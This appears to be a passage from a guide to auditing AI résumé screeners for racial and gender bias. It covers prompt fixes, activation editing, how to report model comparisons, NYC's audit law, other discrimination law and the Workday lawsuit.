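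If recruiters follow a screener in 90 percent of cases and treat everyone equally in the rest, a callback gap of 4 points shrinks only to 3.6. But 90 percent is the highest rate the experiment found, so recruiters may often narrow the gap more. Earlier work cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that when there were fewer applications, recruiters still shortlisted between 18 and 31 percent of the applicants whom software had ranked in the bottom half. They are unlikely to do so at the scale of the pymetrics data, where each position received about 2,400 applications.

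The effect of a model's preference could also depend on how the vendor presents the results. Some pymetrics clients saw two categories, others saw red, yellow and green labels, and others saw five tiers. A preference changes the label only for applicants near a boundary, so an auditor should test the labels recruiters see as well as the model's raw scores.

### Correcting a gap with a prompt

The easiest response to a gap is to tell the model not to discriminate, which works the same way with proprietary and open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions: a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, a warning against favouring or penalising any group, an instruction to check assumptions, and a long statement about fairness.

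All four seemed to work with simple prompts, but gaps appeared when the prompt included a description of Meta. The table shows the racial gaps in percentage points. A negative value means the model favoured Black applicants.

| Model | Legal reminder | Warning | Check assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.3 | −7.1 | −9.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −11.3 | −7.1 | −7.5 | −9.6 |
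| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.2 | −10.8 | −5.4 | −11.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −12.6 | −9.9 | −7.2 | −11.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −14.4 | −4.1 | −14.9 | −13.0 |

No instruction worked best for every model. GPT-4o had almost no gap under the legal reminder, but Claude had its largest. The warning worked best for Mistral, but Gemini's gap was twice as large with the warning as with the advice to check assumptions. Each figure comes from only 220 to 240 pairs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The published results also don't include a version without an instruction, so they show that gaps remained despite the instructions but not whether the instructions reduced them.

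Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models to explain their reasoning and, separately, adding a statement to the prompt that encouraged diversity and inclusion. Neither change consistently reduced gender bias, although both worked better on pay recommendations than on other measures.

Removing names before the model reads the résumé is more dependable than an instruction, but hobbies and languages can still reveal the applicant's group, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* notes.

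### Editing the model's activations

With an open-weight model, an employer can change how the model processes a résumé. The lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers are called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to race or gender. Karvonen and Marks neutralised these patterns in four steps:

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group.
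2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, which gives a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. They adjusted this for how much each number normally varies and scaled the direction to a length of one. Call the result $u$.
3. They measured where each group's average falls along that direction and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. As the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

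$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Suppose the White average along the race direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. If a résumé measures 2.8 under a White name and 1.1 under a Black name, the edit moves both values to 2. It doesn't change the activations in any other direction, so the model can still use information about skills and experience. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer.

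The table shows the results with the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions. The last column is the change, in percentage points, on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.9 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
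| Gemma 3 12B | −10.3 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |

The same edit worked in settings it wasn't designed for. With a description of General Motors and a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, it cut average racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to 0.6 or less. It also reduced gaps between applicants from historically Black and mostly White colleges, though in Gemma 3 12B it overshot, leaving a gap of about 2 points in favour of the mostly White ones.

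The averages make the edit look a little more reliable than it was. The paper reports that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 percent, but this is true only of the averages. When the prompt included advice to check assumptions, the edited Gemma 3 12B still accepted women 5.4 percentage points more often than men.

The edit can also change how strict a model is. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54 to 67 percent, with increases for both races. Mistral's fell from 40 to 33 percent, almost entirely because the model accepted fewer Black applicants. An employer would have to reset the cut-off after editing and then measure the gap again.

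A model's MMLU score is also an imperfect guide to how much the edit harms its screening, because MMLU doesn't test whether the model can recognise the better applicant. An employer should test this again on the edited model. The experiment compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, so correcting a gap for disabled or older applicants would need separate directions and tests.

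### What this means for choosing a model

Two of the models appear in both the accuracy test and the editing experiment, and they show the trade-off an employer might face:

| | Claude 4 Sonnet (proprietary) | Gemma 3 12B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better candidate, real résumés | 92% | 81% |
| Racial gap with the Meta description | −8.9 | −10.3 |
| Racial gap after editing | Users can't edit it | −0.2 |

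Claude was better than Gemma at recognising the stronger candidate, but its users could only try different prompts, remove names or change the cut-off. Gemma's users could almost eliminate the racial gap, though the effect on its accuracy is unknown. Both models date from 2025, and Gemma is small, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence that open-weight models are less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is also open-weight, picked the better candidate on real résumés 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the proprietary GPT-4o-mini.

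Open weights are an advantage only if someone edits the model, which requires control over the software that runs it. An employer who rents an open-weight model through an ordinary interface doesn't have that control. Employers without it, or without engineers to edit and retest the model, should choose the screener that best combines accuracy with a small demographic gap on their own jobs, whether or not its weights are public. A vendor that builds screeners for many employers is better placed to edit a model, and its customers can ask for the gap and the accuracy before and after the edit.

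## How to report a comparison of models

Most readers of a model comparison can't rerun it, so they need enough detail to judge what the auditor tested, how certain the result is, and whether it applies to their own screener.

### What to include, and in what order

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim, naming the groups, jobs and type of decision | The reader can check whether the evidence supports it. |
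| Exact model versions, hosts, settings and test dates | A model's name can cover several versions that behave differently. |
| The demographic cue, and how often each model recognised it | A model can look fair because it missed the cue. |
| Answer formats and the full prompt, including any company description | Either one can create or remove a gap. |
| Each model's acceptance rate | The same gap does more harm when few applicants succeed. |
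| Gaps with intervals, for each group, combination of groups and type of job | An average can hide opposite gaps. |
| Tests of the differences between models | Separate tests of each model don't show which one has the larger gap. |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, by model and group | Missing answers can be numerous enough to change the result. |
| The detection floor | Without it, "no gap found" may only mean that the test was small. |
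| Funding and the authors' employers | Readers can look harder at choices that favour a sponsor. |
| Prompts, résumés and the models' raw answers | Other people can check the analysis and extend it. |

Readers may need exact model versions to judge whether two audits disagree. Gaebler and colleagues name the snapshot of GPT-3.5 they used, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, but Gao and colleagues give only a release date, May 2023, so readers can't tell whether the two audits' opposite findings concern the same model.

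Vohra and Ravikiran give a good example of disclosure. They state that one author works at Amazon Web Services and that Google supplied cloud credits for their requests to Gemini, one of the five models they tested. They published their code, prompts and raw responses. They also kept the 36 planned comparisons separate from the five extensions they ran after the main analysis.

An auditor who used real résumés can't publish them without exposing the applicants, but can still publish the prompts and scores. Holding back some invented résumés for future tests is also sensible, in case developers train on the published ones.

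### A badly written report and a better one

Three rows of Gao and colleagues' results are enough to show the difference. A careless auditor who looked only at which racial gaps were statistically significant might write:

> Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are fair. Gemma-4-31B is racially biased (p < 0.001), so employers should avoid open-weight models.

The p-value is correct, but the conclusions don't follow from it. A better report of the same results would begin with a claim that the data support:

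> In yes-or-no decisions on short invented profiles for entry-level US jobs, each of the three models accepted Black and White names at rates within one percentage point of each other. Claude 3 Haiku accepted women 5.8 points more often than men. The other two models had gender gaps of less than half a point.

The figures come next. Gaps are in percentage points with 95 percent intervals, and a negative gap favours Black or female names.

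| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Proprietary | Proprietary | Open-weight |
| Accepted, racial test | 25% | 78% | 53% |
| Racial gap | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| Detection floor, race | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Discordant pairs, race | 9.5% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Accepted, gender test | 25% | 81% | 53% |
| Gender gap | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
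| Impact ratio, gender | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The report then compares the models and states what is missing:

Gemma-4-31B favoured Black names more than GPT-5.4-mini did, by 0.53 points (0.13 to 0.93). This difference is significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the six comparisons among the three models, but not if the gaps are converted to standard deviations to allow for the different acceptance rates. The data don't show whether Claude 3 Haiku's racial gap differs from either of the others. Names were the only demographic cue, and the models ran at temperature zero with no job or company description. The paper doesn't give model snapshots, test dates, the host for each model, the number of unusable answers, or separate racial gaps for men and women. It also reports no check that the models recognised the names, and has no funding statement or link to the raw answers.

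An employer who relied on the careless version might choose Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the three with a large gap. Gemma-4-31B's decisions changed least often when the name changed. This consistency made the estimate of its racial gap precise, which is partly why the gap is statistically significant despite being small.

The better report also says nothing about open-weight models in general, since it covers only one.

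### League tables and single scores

A league table ranks models from fairest to most biased, usually by a single score. There are good arguments for publishing one. Employers have to choose a model, and many have nobody who can interpret a page of intervals. A public ranking may also pressure developers. Yashwant and colleagues cite audits of commercial face-analysis software as evidence that public, reproducible tests by outsiders change what vendors do.

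The trouble starts with the score. Suppose an auditor ignores the direction of each gap and averages the sizes of the racial and gender gaps. Four of Gao and colleagues' models would score as follows, with lower scores ranking as fairer:

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 1.93 |
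| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 2.02 |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo have almost the same score but favour opposite groups, so an employer who switched from one to the other would change which applicants lose interviews.

The order of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 depends on how much the race and gender gaps each count. GLM-5.1 is ahead when they count equally, but DeepSeek-V3.1 would be ahead if race made up more than about 72 percent of the score. The data can't determine the right weights, so the ranking partly reflects the auditor's opinion about which gap matters more.

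The score also doesn't measure whether a model can identify the better applicant. If developers trained their models to do well on a score based on names, the models might learn to ignore names but still respond to hobbies or colleges.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue against relying on any single number. They calculated nine measures for a résumé-ranking system and found that the measures could disagree. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist were within their limits, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality were borderline. One of the borderline results concerned the neutral baseline, so a warning from this system isn't always a sign of demographic bias. Despite their argument against single numbers, their automated report adds a composite risk score to its "pass", "investigate" and "fail" labels. It also applies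 a strict threshold to the results meant for researchers and a looser one to those meant for executives and lawyers. The report labels both, but an executive who sees only the looser result could miss a problem.

For each demographic gap, a fairer summary would sort models into those clearly inside a margin that the auditor fixed in advance, those clearly outside it, and those too uncertain to place. With a margin of one point, all three models in the worked report are inside it on race, and only Claude 3 Haiku is outside it on gender. An employer can then rule out models with large gaps without relying on a ranking that the data don't support.

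### New York City's audit rule

New York City's audit law, Local Law 144, applies to tools that substantially help an employer assess candidates for jobs or promotion, including at the screening stage. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

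*The Rules of the City of New York* set out the auditor's calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

An impact ratio measured at the median can understate the disparity at a more selective cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the rates are about 11.8 and 8.3 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.70. An employer this selective should also report the ratio at its own cut-off.

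The rules don't require intervals, although small groups can make the ratios very unstable. In the city's sample table, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

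A paired-résumé test can't normally replace this audit, because the law requires historical data from real applicants. If there is too little, the auditor may use test data instead. The department sets no standard for test data, so matched résumés might qualify if the summary explains how the auditor developed them. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. An employer can therefore comply without testing for bias against disabled or older applicants.

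The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though discrimination law may. Enforcement has been weak too. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the law firm expects pressure for a stricter approach. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes to the rules through June 2027, so they look stable for now. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

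### Discrimination law elsewhere

US federal law prohibits employers from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, whichever group benefits, so a callback gap in either direction is a warning sign. Federal law also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group, even if the employer didn't intend it. Selection rates among real applicants are the usual evidence of disparate impact.

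Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The order didn't repeal the statutes, and applicants can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected few or no new federal disparate-impact cases but more state claims and private lawsuits.

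Several states have their own rules:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, Mills reports.
- In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. Mills adds that the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.
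- New York State has amended its Human Rights Law on disparate impact. As JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains, an employer defending a practice must show that it is consistent with business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. Mills describes the new version as requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination but doesn't say when it takes effect, so employers there will need to check the statute for the date.

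If an employer's own report shows that another model was equally accurate and had a smaller disparity, an applicant might use the report to argue under New York State's test that a less discriminatory practice was available. The employer should record why it chose the model it did.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Gao and colleagues summarise the resulting duties as conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force, postponing these duties for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027.

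### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* may clarify how much responsibility a software vendor shares with employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, and in July 2024 the court allowed the claims to proceed. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the lawsuit treats Workday as an agent of the employers, not as an employer. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination.

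Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law.

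The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. In them, Workday opposed nationwide classes that it estimated could include millions of applicants, and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

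The disability claim in the Workday case concerns indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, and a test that changes only names can't show how a model treats them. Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features separately. If so, a result for the product in general can't show what happened to applicants at a particular company, and an auditor should record the configuration along with the model.

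### Why an employer still needs its own audit

A published test of GPT-5.4-mini or Gemma-4-31B can help an employer decide which models to consider, but it doesn't test the employer's screener, because the employer will have its own prompt, cut-off, jobs and applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that clearing a model with one answer format doesn't clear it for the others a company might use. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each application of a language model needs its own audit.

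Buying the screener from a vendor doesn't remove this responsibility. New York City's guidance makes the employer responsible for ensuring that an audit took place. Sarah Bana makes a similar point about legal risk in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. She co-authored the study by Bommasani and colleagues of applications screened by a single vendor. The Workday case might make vendors liable too, but that wouldn't excuse employers.

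A vendor's audit may also provide little information about bias in hiring for the employer's own jobs. New York City lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The other companies needn't have hired for similar positions. Dunham notes that US employment law assesses adverse impact separately for each position, and the single-vendor study found disparities in individual positions that didn't appear in the pooled figures. Employers should therefore ask vendors for results and applicant numbers for each type of job.

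An employer's audit uses a paired-résumé test on the real prompt before launch to check whether the screener reacts to demographic cues, and tracks selection rates among real applicants after launch.

### When a report expires

New York City's one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, but a screener can change several times in a year. The report should list the changes that would make its results out of date and what to rerun after each.

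| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model version | The whole audit, with the old version alongside if it is still available |
| Prompt or company description | The paired-résumé test and the check of whether the model picks better applicants |
| Cut-off | The acceptance rates, gaps and impact ratios, recalculated from saved scores |
| Type of job | Both tests, with new résumés written for those jobs |
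| Host or compression | A fixed set of earlier requests, then the whole audit if the answers have changed |

Changing the cut-off is the easiest case, because an auditor who saved every score can apply the new cut-off without sending new requests to the model. If the screener answers only yes or no, making the prompt stricter or more lenient in effect changes the cut-off, and the auditor has to run the test again.

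A proprietary model can change without notice, so the employer should resend a fixed set of requests every month. Suppose 2 percent of 500 answers changed when the auditor sent the same requests twice on the day of the audit. If 6 percent differ from the original answers three months later, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the employer should repeat the audit. Five hundred answers can be enough to detect a change in the model's behaviour but are too few to tell whether the callback gap has grown.

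Selection rates need regular checks even when the screener stays the same, because the applicants change. A new advertising campaign or layoffs at a nearby company can bring in people with different work histories, and a rule that rarely rejected members of one group may begin to reject many of them.
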